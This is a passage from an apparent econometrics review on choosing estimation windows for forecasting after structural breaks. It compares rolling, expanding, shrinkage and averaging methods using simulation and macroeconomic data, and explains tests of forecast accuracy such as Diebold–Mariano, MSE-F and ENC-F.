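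After a break, the rolling window is the better choice for someone who cares about squared error. Shrinkage beat the expanding window more often, but the rolling window had a larger average gain, even with its occasional losses included. Model averaging with equal priors came close to combining shrinkage's high success rate with the rolling window's large average gain. It beat the expanding window in 93.0% of samples, with an average gain of 12.2%. With the prior of 0.7 on the expanding window, model averaging had about the same success rate as shrinkage, a larger average gain of 7.4%, and about the same tiny loss of accuracy on stable data.

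### Cross-validation and pooling

Pesaran and Timmermann looked for methods that do not require the size of a break and can also do without its date. They set these out in their paper on selecting an estimation window, which appeared in a journal in 2007. One of them is cross-validation, which Inoue and colleagues later used to pick their pilot window. With 100 observations, the forecaster

1. sets aside the last 25 observations;
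2. takes each possible start date from observation 1 to observation 65, and forecasts each of the 25 in turn, using the data from that start date up to the forecast origin;
3. picks the start date with the lowest MSFE;
4. re-estimates the model on all data from that date to observation 100, and forecasts observation 101.

Setting aside more observations would make the comparison less noisy, but it would also favour windows that did well long ago.

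Pooling takes an equal-weighted average of the forecasts from every window of at least 10 observations. Pesaran and Pick later analysed this kind of averaging over windows. A third method weights each forecast in proportion to the inverse of its MSFE from step 2.

Pesaran and Timmermann tested these methods on 5,000 artificial samples for each case, making one forecast at the end of each sample. In their model, $y$ again depends on the previous values of $y$ and $x$, with coefficients of 0.9 and 1, and $x$ is also persistent. The table gives each method's MSFE relative to that of the full-sample forecast when there are 100 observations and the coefficient on $x$ rises from 1 to 1.5 (the smaller break) or to 2 (the larger).

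| Forecast | No break | Smaller, at 50 | Larger, at 50 | Smaller, at 75 | Larger, at 75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post-break data, known date | – | 0.803 | 0.478 | 0.750 | 0.369 |
| Post-break data, estimated date | 1.017 | 0.862 | 0.487 | 0.863 | 0.400 |
| Cross-validation | 1.032 | 0.833 | 0.493 | 0.828 | 0.559 |
| Pooling | 1.030 | 0.825 | 0.546 | 0.791 | 0.563 |
| Inverse-MSFE weights | 1.014 | 0.844 | 0.670 | 0.873 | 0.764 |

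After the smaller break, pooling was the most accurate method available to a forecaster who didn't know about the break. After the larger one, estimating the break date and using only later data worked better. Pesaran and Timmermann's explanation is that large breaks are easy to find, but when a break is small, it is better not to commit to a date.

Cross-validation did poorly when the larger break came at observation 75, in large part because the latest start date it allows is observation 65. Every candidate window therefore includes at least ten pre-break observations. Telling the forecaster the true break date left the ratio unchanged at 0.559. Inverse-MSFE weights have the same limit and also spread the weight over many long windows, whereas pooling includes some windows that start after the break.

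They also tried to balance bias against variance directly by estimating the best number of pre-break observations to keep. This usually did slightly worse than dropping all data from before the estimated break. With the larger break at observation 75, for example, the ratio was 0.429, compared with 0.400 when all the earlier data were dropped. Errors in the estimated break and noise variances outweighed the small gain the method could offer.

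Discarding the data before an estimated break was risky when only the noise changed. When the noise's standard deviation rose fourfold at observation 75, doing so raised the MSFE by 21% relative to forecasts from the full sample. Pooling raised it by 4%.

Old data can also become useful again if a coefficient returns to its earlier value. In samples with two breaks, where the coefficient on past $y$ fell from 0.9 to 0.7 and then returned to 0.9, cross-validation cut the MSFE by only 7%, compared with 47% when the coefficient fell a second time, to 0.5. Pesaran and Timmermann found no method that was best throughout, but thought that estimating a break date and then cross-validating over earlier start dates was fairly robust.

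Post-break forecasts look much better in Pesaran and Timmermann's experiment than in Clark and McCracken's, mostly because the breaks are larger. Break size is measured here by $D^2$, the average squared amount by which the break moves the forecasts. Relative to a noise variance of 1, $D^2$ is about 5.3 for Pesaran and Timmermann's larger break and 1.3 for their smaller one. It is only about 0.4 for Clark and McCracken's larger break in the less persistent series, about a third of the value for Pesaran and Timmermann's smaller break.

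### What artificial data cannot show

Artificial data let a researcher change one thing and hold everything else fixed. This is useful for studying breaks because a real series that has a break has no otherwise identical copy without one. *SynForecast* (2026), which describes a generator of artificial series for forecasting research, compares pairs of monthly series that are identical until one of them shifts to a new level. A neural network that used only the last 18 observations was almost unaffected by shifts before that period and strongly affected by shifts within it. A version of exponential smoothing fitted to the whole history lost a little accuracy from any shift at least six observations old.

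But the researcher also chooses the size of the breaks, which can determine the result. In one of Djogbenou's simulations, a mid-sample break triples the coefficient on the common factor and raises the constant from 1 to 5. With 100 series and 100 observations, the selected window had an RMSFE 0.46 times that of the full sample. A version that used the true coefficients and factors had a ratio of 0.44, so not knowing them increased the error only slightly. Clark and McCracken's forecaster lost half the possible gain because their break was much harder to detect.

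Simulation designers also choose when breaks occur and how many there are. Eklund and colleagues put the break ten periods after forecasting began, in a model where $y$ depends only on its own past. When the coefficient moved by 0.4, a rolling window of 20 observations had about the same RMSFE as the full sample. Averaging over all windows gave an RMSFE 2% to 6% lower than the full sample's. When the coefficient moved from −0.6 to 0.8, the rolling window's RMSFE was 0.48 times the full sample's, and the average's was 0.67 times. When the coefficient didn't change, the rolling window's RMSFE was 9% to 12% higher than the full sample's, and the average's was at most 2% higher.

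They also simulated a mean that kept shifting, by up to one standard deviation of the noise in either direction. With a 10% chance of a shift each period, the 20-observation window had a ratio of 0.41, much better than averaging's 0.60. With a 1% chance, the two were nearly equal, at 0.88 and 0.90. A forecaster would need to know which of these processes their series resembles before using this ranking of methods.

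In Clark and McCracken's experiment, the forecaster's model contains the right predictors, and the noise is normal with constant variance. Real models omit relevant predictors, and financial returns have many extreme values and periods of high volatility. A short window might therefore handle a slow change that the model omits better than these simulations suggest, but it might handle a single extreme observation worse.

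Simulations also don't show how likely a break is. On stable data, the 40-observation rolling window raised the MSFE by 0.058, and after the larger break at observation 80 it lowered it by 0.139. If those were the only two possibilities, the rolling window would be worth using only when the chance of the break exceeded 29%. That threshold is 14% for model averaging with equal priors and 5% for shrinkage with a window of 40.

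## Forecast comparisons on economic and financial data

The benefit of a rolling window depends on how often real series break, how large the breaks are, and how long ago they happened. Economists therefore also run the forecasting loop on historical data.

### Twelve forecasting problems

Clark and McCracken tried their methods on twelve problems in the 2004 paper. Six concern the United States:

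- quarterly GDP growth, predicted from past growth and interest rates;
- quarterly core inflation, which leaves out food and energy prices, predicted from its own past;
- the monthly change in the unemployment rate, also predicted from its own past;
- the quarterly change in the interest rate on three-month Treasury bills, which are short-term government debt;
- the monthly return on the S&P 500 share index, minus the one-month interest rate;
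- the monthly change in the exchange rate between the dollar and the Swiss franc.

The other six are quarterly GDP growth in Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan and the United Kingdom, each predicted from its own past values. Earlier researchers had found signs of instability in several of the twelve.

Clark and McCracken forecast one period ahead in two periods, 1976–89 and 1990–2003. The exchange-rate forecasts start in 1980 because the data begin in 1973. The rolling window covers ten years, or six for the exchange rate. The table shows each method's RMSE divided by that of the expanding window. The mixture is the theoretically recommended average of the expanding and post-break forecasts, with an estimated break and weight.

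| Problem | Rolling, 1976–89 | Rolling, 1990–2003 | Shrinkage, 1976–89 | Shrinkage, 1990–2003 | Mixture, 1976–89 | Mixture, 1990–2003 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US GDP growth | 0.978 | 0.959 | 0.981 | 0.946 | 0.991 | 0.991 |
| US core inflation | 1.048 | 1.102 | 1.009 | 0.987 | 1.150 | 1.116 |
| US unemployment | 1.030 | 1.012 | 1.000 | 0.994 | 1.001 | 0.992 |
| Treasury bill rate | 1.027 | 0.747 | 1.007 | 0.930 | 1.063 | 1.007 |
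| US stock returns | 1.039 | 1.052 | 1.004 | 1.001 | 1.052 | 1.054 |
| Dollar–franc rate | 1.048 | 1.082 | 1.005 | 0.996 | 1.021 | 1.038 |
| Canada, GDP growth | 0.989 | 0.863 | 0.984 | 0.941 | 1.000 | 0.908 |
| France, GDP growth | 1.009 | 1.034 | 0.981 | 0.993 | 0.983 | 0.957 |
| Germany, GDP growth | 1.012 | 1.043 | 0.995 | 1.000 | 1.018 | 0.992 |
| Italy, GDP growth | 0.994 | 0.912 | 0.996 | 0.979 | 1.003 | 0.932 |
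| Japan, GDP growth | 0.937 | 0.927 | 0.966 | 0.973 | 0.905 | 0.944 |
| UK, GDP growth | 1.039 | 0.880 | 1.007 | 0.990 | 0.998 | 0.825 |

These are ratios of RMSEs, while those in the simulation tables are ratios of MSFEs. An RMSE ratio of 0.95 corresponds to an MSFE ratio of about 0.90, so gains and losses look roughly half as large here.

The plain rolling window beat the expanding window in 10 of the 24 cases. Shrinking the rolling-window estimates towards the expanding-window ones matched or beat the expanding window in 18 cases, and was never more than 0.9% worse. The next table summarises these and other methods over all 24 cases.

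| Method | Cases below 1 | Lowest ratio | Highest ratio | Average ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rolling window | 10 | 0.747 | 1.102 | 0.990 |
| Rolling window with shrinkage | 16 (and 2 ties) | 0.930 | 1.009 | 0.986 |
| Post-break data, estimated date | 11 | 0.814 | 1.254 | 1.009 |
| Best mixture, break estimated | 12 (and 1 tie) | 0.825 | 1.150 | 0.998 |
| Model averaging, equal priors | 14 | 0.882 | 1.086 | 0.985 |
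| Model averaging, prior of 0.7 on the expanding window | 15 (and 1 tie) | 0.935 | 1.018 | 0.988 |
| Exponential weights, $\gamma=0.99$ | 14 | 0.904 | 1.065 | 0.985 |

The rolling window's average gain of 1% comes entirely from the Treasury bill rate in 1990–2003. Without that case, its average RMSE ratio to the expanding window is 1.001, compared with 0.988 for shrinkage. In the 14 cases where the rolling window lost, its RMSE was about 4% higher than the expanding window's on average, and shrinkage eliminated that loss. In the 10 cases where it won, its RMSE was about 8% lower, and shrinkage kept slightly under 40% of that gain. Clark and McCracken's simulations showed the same pattern.

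Clark and McCracken prefer shrinkage with a ten-year window to equal-prior model averaging and exponential weights, which have marginally better average ratios but did worse where the expanding window was best, by up to 8.6% and 6.5% respectively. The choice among the three matters little to a forecaster who cares only about average accuracy.

All these figures call for caution because each period has only 56 quarterly forecasts, and Clark and McCracken did not test whether chance could explain the differences. Seven of the twelve problems involve forecasting GDP growth in large economies, which tend to boom and slump together, so they are not independent trials. The data are also revised figures from the end of 2003, not real-time data.

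### Treasury bills, core inflation and stock returns

The Treasury bill model has one predictor, the previous quarter's gap between six-month and three-month interest rates. In 1976–89 the expanding window had an RMSE of 1.62 percentage points, and the rolling window's was 2.7% higher. In 1990–2003 the expanding window's RMSE was 0.54 points and the rolling window's was 0.41, a reduction of 25%, or 44% in MSFE.

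Clark and McCracken attribute this reversal to timing. A likely reason is the period from 1979 to 1982, when US interest rates were exceptionally high and volatile. Least squares gives the most influence to observations where the predictor takes extreme values, so those few years can dominate the estimated coefficient. An expanding window always includes them, but a ten-year window has dropped them by about the end of 1992.

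The methods that look for a break gained much less from this change. Using only the data after a break found by Andrews's test gave a ratio of 1.019 in 1990–2003, and the estimated mixture gave 1.007. The reversed Cusum test, which searches backwards from the newest observation, gave 0.807, but its forecasts had been 8.3% worse in the earlier period. Shrinkage gave 0.930, exponential weights 0.926 and equal-prior model averaging 0.911.

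In ten of the twelve problems, the window that gave better forecasts in the fourteen years before 1990 also gave better forecasts afterwards. The exceptions were Treasury bills and UK GDP growth, where the expanding window was better in the earlier period and the rolling window was better in the later one. For UK GDP growth, the rolling window's ratio fell from 1.039 to 0.880. Past accuracy was therefore of some help in choosing between the windows, but twelve related problems are too few to estimate reliably how much.

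For core inflation and stock returns, discarding old data made forecasts less accurate in both periods. If the coefficients had never changed, the large-sample formula for the effect of a short window implies that the rolling window should have raised the RMSE by about 4% for core inflation and 1.5% for stock returns. The RMSE actually rose by 4.8% and 10.2% for inflation, and by 3.9% and 5.2% for returns. These results show no sign that lower bias offset the extra noise. For stock returns, part of the excess increase may come from extreme months such as the crash of October 1987, which have more influence in a short window than in a long one.

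Clark and McCracken write that no alternative method gave a materially lower RMSE than the expanding window in either application. This is clearly right for stock returns, where the lowest ratio was 0.999. It is a little strong for core inflation, where the reversed Cusum method had a ratio of 0.966 in 1990–2003, exponential weights 0.983 and shrinkage 0.987. Of these methods, only shrinkage came within 1% of the expanding window in the earlier period, so a forecaster would have had little reason to pick them.

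### Why the optimal mixture loses its advantage

In theory, Clark and McCracken's mixture of expanding and rolling forecasts has an expected squared error after a single break at least as low as that of any other such mixture. In the applications, the estimated version was less accurate than the expanding window in 11 of 24 cases, once by 15%. Clark and McCracken attribute this mostly to the difficulty of finding and dating the break, which also caused most of the loss of accuracy in their simulations.

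The break test also makes the mixture close to an all-or-nothing choice. The weight on the expanding forecast is $1/(1+n\,b(1-b)\,q)$. For a mean, $n\,b(1-b)\,q$ is the squared t-statistic for the shift. For a regression with $k$ coefficients and constant noise variance, it is the Wald statistic, the usual measure of evidence for a break, divided by $k$. The forecaster uses the mixture only if the Wald statistic is significant. With one coefficient, the critical value in Andrews's test is 8.85, so the mixture's estimated weight on the expanding forecast is below $1/9.85$, or about 0.10. With five coefficients, the critical value is about 18, which limits the weight to roughly 0.2.

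The forecaster therefore either ignores the break or moves at least four fifths of the weight to post-break data. Weights of around one half, which are best for moderate breaks, never occur. The problem is made worse because the test picks the date at which the coefficients appear to change most, which exaggerates the size of the change.

For core inflation in 1976–89, forecasts from post-break data alone had an RMSE 25% above the expanding window's, and the mixture reduced this gap only to 15%. Shrinkage, which limits how much the forecast can depend on the estimated break, had an RMSE 2.9% above the expanding window's with the same break dates. The gap was 4.8% for the simple ten-year window, which ignores the tests.

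Clark and McCracken also required at least five years of data on each side of a break, so their test could not detect more recent breaks. The approach worked well when a break was large and old enough. UK GDP growth in 1990–2003 seems to be such a case. Post-break data gave a ratio of 0.814 and the mixture gave 0.825, both better than the ten-year window's 0.880.

### Fifty forecasts on real-time data

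In *Averaging Forecasts from VARs with Uncertain Instabilities* (2007), Clark and McCracken moved to real-time data and larger models. A vector autoregression, or VAR, is a set of equations in which each variable depends on past values of all the variables. Central banks often use small VARs to forecast output, inflation and a short-term interest rate together. These models have many coefficients; with three variables and four lags, each equation has thirteen, including the constant.

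For each quarter from 1970 to 2005, Clark and McCracken estimated the models on the output and price figures published by then and forecast from the current quarter to two years ahead. They scored forecasts of GDP and its price index against the second published estimates. They used three measures of output and two of inflation, giving six sets of variables, and made 50 forecasts from each set. Some used an expanding window and others a rolling window of 60 quarters. Others modelled changes in inflation instead of its level, let the coefficients drift, weighted recent data more heavily, allowed for breaks in the constant, or measured inflation relative to a slowly moving trend.

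They then combined the forecasts in 32 ways and ranked these combinations alongside six individual models. The table gives average ranks, from 1 (best) to 38 (worst). The first column covers all variables, and the other two leave out interest rates.

| Forecast | All cases | Output and inflation, 1970–84 | Output and inflation, 1985–2005 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of univariate model and VAR with inflation trend | 6.4 | 10.4 | 5.5 |
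| Average of all 50 forecasts | 14.5 | 13.4 | 16.6 |
| Univariate model | 17.3 | 21.8 | 13.9 |
| VAR, expanding window | 23.0 | 28.1 | 21.1 |
| Average of expanding and rolling VAR | 29.2 | 30.0 | 29.7 |

A univariate model uses only the past of the variable it predicts. (In the text of the paper, Clark and McCracken give slightly different overall ranks for the first three forecasts: 6.5, 13.6 and 17.7.)

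The average of expanding and rolling forecasts, which Clark and McCracken included because of their own 2004 results, ranked 35th out of 38, below the expanding VAR on its own. For GDP price index inflation one year ahead in 1985–2005, the expanding VAR had an RMSE 6% below the univariate model's, but averaging it with the rolling VAR raised the RMSE to 12% above the univariate model's.

The number of coefficients helps explain this. With thirteen coefficients and 120 quarters of data, estimation noise adds about $13/120 = 0.11$ times the noise variance to the expected squared error. A window of 60 quarters adds 0.22, and an equal average of the two forecasts adds 0.135. The average therefore beats the forecast from all 120 quarters only if it brings a sizeable reduction in bias. The formula probably understates the noise for models this large. Averaging the VAR with a univariate model lowers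 the noise, because the univariate model has at most three coefficients.

This result counts against a plain 50:50 average of two noisy models, but the 2007 comparison did not test everything the 2004 paper proposed. It left out rolling estimates shrunk towards expanding ones, and its 60-quarter window did not depend on a break test.

The most accurate combination also discounts old data. Its VAR subtracts a trend from inflation and the interest rate. Each quarter the trend moves 5% of the way towards the latest inflation figure, so it weights past inflation exponentially. The univariate models for inflation and the interest rate use a rolling window of 40 quarters, but each has only one coefficient, so the short window adds little noise. The forecasts can therefore adapt to a new level of inflation without the forecaster having to re-estimate thirteen coefficients from recent data alone.

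For GDP growth one year ahead, this combination's RMSE was 14% below the univariate benchmark's in 1970–84 and 8% below it in 1985–2005. For inflation in the GDP price index, it was about 3% lower in both periods. These results come from the models that use GDP growth and that price index. For growth in the current and next quarter, the combination was slightly worse than the benchmark in the later period.

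Most methods did worse against the univariate model after 1984. The average of all 50 forecasts ranked well ahead of it for output and inflation in 1970–84 but behind it in 1985–2005. Averages were still more dependable than single models. The correlation between a method's ranks in the two periods was about 85% for averages and 60% for single models, so a combination that ranked well before 1985 was likely to rank well afterwards.

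Simple averages also did at least as well as most of the elaborate ones. Weighting the forecasts by their past accuracy made little difference, and regressions that estimated a separate, almost unrestricted weight for each of the 50 forecasts did worst. Clark and McCracken attribute this to the difficulty of estimating many weights from a short record, which is also a problem for the optimal mixture.

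### Forecasting the range of outcomes

A density forecast gives a probability to every range of outcomes, so it can show how likely a recession is as well as the most likely rate of growth. Jore, Mitchell and Vahey (2008), in *Combining Forecast Densities from VARs with Uncertain Instabilities*, made density forecasts from the same real-time data and found much stronger support for rolling windows in the later period.

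They estimated 68 models and weighted each by its logarithmic score, which is higher when the model assigned a higher probability density to the actual outcome. For forecasts of current-quarter GDP growth, rolling-window models received almost all the weight by the end of the 1985–2005 period. In 1970–84, rolling-window models received about 0.5%, and a single group of expanding-window models received 98.6%.

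Such extreme weights exaggerate the difference between the models. The weights depend on the exponential of the summed scores, so a model that scores 0.1 higher per quarter receives about 3,000 times as much weight after 80 quarters. The switch from one kind of window to the other is still striking, and Jore and colleagues' tests of individual models are consistent with it. A two-lag model of GDP growth gave misleading probabilities in 1985–2005 when they estimated it on an expanding window, but acceptable probabilities when they used a rolling window of 40 quarters. In 1970–84 the expanding version did better.

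The reason is the Great Moderation, a fall in the volatility of the US economy in the mid-1980s. An expanding window mixes data from before and after the fall, so it overstates how uncertain growth has become. In Clark and McCracken's study, the univariate model's current-quarter errors for annualised GDP growth had an RMSE of 4.55 percentage points in 1970–84 and 1.76 in 1985–2005. A forecaster who gives equal weight to both periods would estimate a standard deviation of

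$$\sqrt{\frac{4.55^2+1.76^2}{2}}\approx 3.4.$$

If expected growth is 3% and errors are normal, the chance of negative growth is 19% with a standard deviation of about 3.4, but 4% with the recent standard deviation of 1.76. The pairwise average that Clark and McCracken had recommended gave probabilities of 10% to 20% for most of the decade before 2005, but output shrank in only one of that decade's 40 quarters.

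A change in volatility has little effect on the best point forecast, because it does not bias the coefficients. In Pesaran and Timmermann's simulations, discarding data made forecasts less accurate when only the noise had changed. But a change in volatility directly affects the estimated range of outcomes, so a forecaster could sensibly estimate the coefficients on a long window and the error variance on a short one.

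Rolling windows did not always perform best. For interest rates one year ahead in 1985–2005, a VAR with an expanding window received more than 96% of the weight. No method that Jore and colleagues tried gave reliable probabilities for interest rates.

### Forecasting just after a break

A forecaster who suspects that the economy has just changed has few observations from after the change, and agencies will still revise many of them. Hännikäinen (2016) studied this situation for US GDP growth and inflation in *Selection of an estimation window in the presence of data revisions*, using a model that predicts each only from its own previous value.

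Hännikäinen looked at the ten quarters after each of two apparent breaks. The period for GDP growth starts at the end of 2008, during the financial crisis, and the period for inflation in the GDP price index starts in the second quarter of 1982, when inflation was falling. The table shows each method's root mean squared error divided by that of the expanding window. Each range covers four versions of the test, which differ in the data used for estimation and in whether the target is the first published figure or a much later one.

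| Method | GDP growth, 2008–11 | Inflation, 1982–84 |
|---|---|---|
| Rolling, 20 quarters | 1.03–1.21 | 1.46–1.53 |
| Rolling, 40 quarters | 1.00–1.12 | 1.29–1.35 |
| Exponential weights, $\gamma=0.95$ | 1.00–1.17 | 1.10–1.15 |
| Average over windows | 0.99–1.08 | 1.20–1.23 |

Using all the data was the best or nearly the best choice in both episodes, even though each followed a visible change. Hännikäinen explains this partly by noting that old data remain useful for estimating the coefficients if a break mainly changed the volatility. A rolling window also cannot help much at first, because ten quarters after a break, 30 of the 40 quarters in a 40-quarter window still predate it.

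The inflation result probably has another cause as well. A model for the level of inflation pulls each forecast towards the average in its estimation window. In 1982 a five-year window contained mostly high inflation, while a longer one also included the lower inflation of the 1960s, and these older data were more useful when inflation fell. Hännikäinen's results from modelling the change in inflation, which removes the pull towards a past average, support this explanation. The 40-quarter window's ratios fell to between 0.96 and 1.05, and the expanding window's own errors also became smaller. The choice of model therefore mattered at least as much as the choice of window.

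Forecasters usually estimate a model on the latest published series, in which agencies have revised the old figures many times and the newest hardly at all. Estimating on the figures as first published instead makes the estimation data resemble the figure from which the forecast starts. With an expanding window, this cut the forecast error by 4% to 14% when the target was the first published figure.

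Each of these comparisons uses ten forecasts, and Hännikäinen chose the starting dates partly by looking at graphs of the full series. With the periods extended to twenty quarters, the expanding window was still usually the most accurate, but its lead for inflation narrowed, as the 40-quarter window's loss fell from about 30% to between 10% and 18%. In Hännikäinen's simulations, too, the expanding window did best soon after a break and its advantage shrank over time, as the formula for the best window implies.

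### Nearly 200 British and American series

Studies of a few well-known series may reflect the peculiarities of those series. In *Forecasting in the presence of recent structural change*, Eklund, Kapetanios and Price (2011) applied a two-coefficient model, which predicts each series from its previous value, to 94 UK and 97 US quarterly series. The table gives the median ratio of each method's root mean squared error to that of the expanding window.

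| Method | UK, 1992–99 | UK, 2000–08 | US, 1975–86 | US, 1986–97 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rolling, 40 quarters | 0.974 | 0.959 | 1.033 | 0.999 |
| Rolling, 60 quarters | 0.984 | 0.987 | 1.007 | 1.029 |
| Average over windows | 0.951 | 0.949 | 1.034 | 1.008 |
| Exponential weights, $\gamma=0.95$ | 0.958 | 0.963 | 1.046 | 1.004 |
| Monitoring for breaks | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

For the typical UK series, discounting old data improved the forecasts, and averaging over windows improved them most. For the typical US series, discounting made forecasts worse in 1975–86 and made little difference in 1986–97. The US data for 1998–2008 gave weak evidence in favour of averaging.

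Forecasting began with 60 quarters of data for each country, so the disadvantage of a short window was similar. The difference must come from the series themselves. Eklund and colleagues tested for breaks over the whole sample and found them in 33 of the UK series but only 6 of the US ones. The UK data start in 1977, in a period of high inflation, so a rolling window in the 1990s discarded years that were unlike that decade. A US rolling window in the late 1970s discarded the calm early 1960s and kept the turbulent years that followed.

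The results behind these averages varied widely between series. In 2000–08 the 40-quarter window's error was 51% higher than the expanding window's for one UK series and 99% lower for another. Averaging over windows raised the error by at most 30% in that period, relative to the expanding window. Monitoring for breaks raised it by at most 4%, but left the typical forecast unchanged.

Eklund and colleagues contrast their results with a related study of VARs by Clark and McCracken, which concluded that fixed rolling windows and exponential weights were consistently among the worst approaches. The two findings are compatible, because a structural change large enough to justify a rolling window in a small model may be far too small to justify one in a VAR. Cutting a sample from 60 to 40 quarters raises the expected squared error by about 2% of the noise variance in a model with two coefficients,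 but by about 11% in a VAR equation with thirteen.

### Outliers and the years after 2020

The pandemic created a different problem from a lasting break. US output fell at an annual rate of about 30% in the second quarter of 2020 and rose at a similar rate in the third. Suppose growth normally has a standard deviation of 2 percentage points, and each quarter's deviation from the mean is on average 0.3 times the one before. Suppose also that growth is then 30 points below its mean in one quarter, 30 points above it in the next, and normal afterwards.

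Least squares would now estimate the coefficient on past growth as about −0.44 with a rolling window of 40 quarters and about −0.22 with an expanding window of 240 quarters. Both estimates have the wrong sign. The rolling estimate is worse at first but recovers fully after ten years, when the two quarters leave the window. The expanding estimate is still about −0.2 at that point.

Neither window solves this problem, so a forecaster has to deal with the extreme observations directly. Clark and McCracken did this on a smaller scale in 2004. Reunification had distorted German GDP growth in the first quarter of 1991, so they replaced that figure with a forecast from earlier data. They also interpolated French output across the strikes of 1968.

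Older data may have become useful again when US inflation rose in 2021 and 2022, as they did in 1982. A ten-year window ending in 2020 contained only low inflation, while an expanding window that began in 1960 also contained the rapid rises of the 1970s. The pandemic study mentioned earlier found similar rankings of methods under both windows, but this does not show which window gave smaller errors.

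## Testing whether one re-estimated model forecasts better than another

With 50 or 100 forecasts, one model can have a lower MSFE than another by luck, especially if a few large errors decide the comparison. Economists use statistical tests to check whether luck is a plausible explanation. These tests are harder to construct when the forecaster re-estimates the models, because the forecast errors then also reflect errors in the estimated coefficients, and those errors depend on the window.

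### The Diebold–Mariano statistic

Francis Diebold and Roberto Mariano proposed the standard test in 1995. For each period, let $L_t$ be the squared error of forecast 1 minus the squared error of forecast 2, and let $\bar L$ be the average of these differences over all $P$ forecasts. The Diebold–Mariano statistic is

$$DM=\frac{\sqrt P\,\bar L}{\hat\omega}.$$

Here $\hat\omega^2$ estimates the long-run variance of $L_t$, which is its variance plus twice the sum of its covariances with its earlier values. If the two forecasts are equally accurate on average and $L_t$ depends only weakly on its distant past, the statistic is approximately standard normal in large samples. We reject equal accuracy at the 5% level if the statistic is beyond ±1.96. With 100 forecasts, an average difference of 0.2 and an $\hat\omega$ of 1, the statistic is 2, which is just large enough to reject.

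The long-run variance is hard to estimate from a short record, and the researcher must choose a bandwidth, which determines how many past covariances to include. Shin and Schor (2026), in *ForeComp*, compare a survey of professional forecasters with a forecast of no change, using 40 quarters of US output growth from 2007 to 2016. With a bandwidth of 4 and the usual critical value of 1.96, the statistic is 2.24, so the survey looks significantly better. With a bandwidth of 9, the statistic barely changes, to 2.26, but a critical value that allows for the error in $\hat\omega$ is about 2.64, so the difference is no longer significant.

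Shin and Schor recommend the stricter critical values because the usual ones reject equal accuracy too often in short samples. But failing to reject it is weak evidence that two forecasts are equally accurate. Over 1985–2007, a period with more than twice as many quarters, the survey's RMSE was 32% lower than the no-change forecast's, and the difference was highly significant.

### West's correction for estimation error

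Diebold and Mariano's theory treats the forecasts as given. When a forecaster estimates a model, successive forecasts share much of the same data, so their estimation errors are related and may not average out. Kenneth West worked out how to allow for this in 1996. Let $S$ be the long-run variance if the forecaster knew the true coefficients, $V$ the variance that comes from estimating them, and $C$ the covariance between these two sources of error. The corrected long-run variance is

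$$\omega^2=S+2\lambda_1C+\lambda_2V.$$

The factors $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ depend on the estimation window and on $\pi=P/R$, the number of forecasts divided by the number of initial observations. Clark and McCracken (2002), in *Forecast-Based Model Selection in the Presence of Structural Breaks*, list the formulas, which give these values when $P=R$:

| Window | $\lambda_1$ | $\lambda_2$ | $\lambda_1$ if $P=R$ | $\lambda_2$ if $P=R$ |
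|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expanding | $1-\ln(1+\pi)/\pi$ | $2[1-\ln(1+\pi)/\pi]$ | 0.31 | 0.61 |
| Rolling, $\pi\le1$ | $\pi/2$ | $\pi-\pi^2/3$ | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| Fixed | 0 | $\pi$ | 0 | 1 |

For a rolling window with more forecasts than initial observations, the factors are $1-1/(2\pi)$ and $1-1/(3\pi)$. When $P$ is small relative to $R$, both factors are close to zero for all three windows, so estimation error has little effect on the test.

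A test for bias is a simple example. Suppose a series has a constant mean, a forecaster predicts it with the average of the window, and a researcher tests whether the forecast errors average zero. Then $S=V=\sigma^2$ and $C=-\sigma^2$. The covariance is negative because an unexpectedly high outcome makes the current error positive and raises later forecasts, which lowers later errors.

With a fixed window, $\lambda_1$ is zero because the estimation data all come before the first forecast. The same error in the estimated mean enters every forecast, so $\omega^2$ doubles to $2\sigma^2$. With an expanding window the two corrections cancel and $\omega^2=\sigma^2$, and with a rolling window $\omega^2=0.67\sigma^2$. In large samples, a researcher who ran a 5% test and ignored estimation error would find a nonexistent bias about 17% of the time with a fixed window and 1.6% with a rolling window.

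Comparing MSFEs is easier because least squares chooses the coefficients that minimise squared error, so a small error in them has almost no effect on the expected squared error. $V$ and $C$ are then both zero, and the ordinary Diebold–Mariano statistic works in large samples. This holds for two models with different predictors, such as one that forecasts inflation from unemployment and another that uses money growth, provided that their forecasts would still differ with the true coefficients.

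### When one model contains the other

That condition fails when the models are nested and the extra predictors do not improve the forecast. Suppose model 1 predicts inflation from past inflation, and model 2 adds unemployment. If unemployment does not help, its true coefficient is zero. With the true coefficients, both models would make the same forecast in every period, so $L_t$ would always be zero and have no variance.

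The forecaster has to estimate the coefficient on unemployment, and the estimate differs from zero by chance. This adds noise to the larger model's forecasts and raises its expected MSFE. As the estimation sample grows, the average difference and its standard error both shrink towards zero, so the Diebold–Mariano statistic depends on estimation noise even in large samples. Its distribution is not normal and is centred below zero.

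A small calculation shows how far below. Let the outcome be pure noise $u_{t+1}$ with variance $\sigma^2$. Model 1 always forecasts zero, and model 2 forecasts the average $H_t$ of the latest $R$ observations. The difference in squared errors is

$$u_{t+1}^2-(u_{t+1}-H_t)^2=2u_{t+1}H_t-H_t^2.$$

The first term averages zero and the second averages $-\sigma^2/R$. The standard deviation of the difference is about $2\sigma^2/\sqrt R$, so the statistic is centred near $-\tfrac12\sqrt{P/R}$. With 40 observations in the window and 160 forecasts, the centre is about −1. A researcher who requires a value above 1.645 to conclude that the larger model is better will almost never reach that conclusion by chance, but will also miss many predictors that help.

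### MSE-F and ENC-F

Clark and McCracken dealt with this by working out the actual distributions of statistics for nested models. They use one-sided tests, because adding predictors cannot make a model worse if the forecaster knows the true coefficients. The statistic MSE-F compares the two MSFEs:

$$\text{MSE-F}=P\times\frac{\text{MSFE}_1-\text{MSFE}_2}{\text{MSFE}_2}.$$

ENC-F is a test of forecast encompassing. A small model's forecast encompasses a larger model's if the larger model's forecast contains no additional useful information. With $\hat u_1$ and $\hat u_2$ as the two forecast errors,

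$$\text{ENC-F}=P\times\frac{\frac1P\sum\hat u_1(\hat u_1-\hat u_2)}{\text{MSFE}_2}.$$

The numerator is positive if the small model's errors tend to be larger when the two forecasts disagree in the larger model's favour. MSE-t and ENC-t have the same numerators but divide them by a standard error, as the Diebold–Mariano statistic does.

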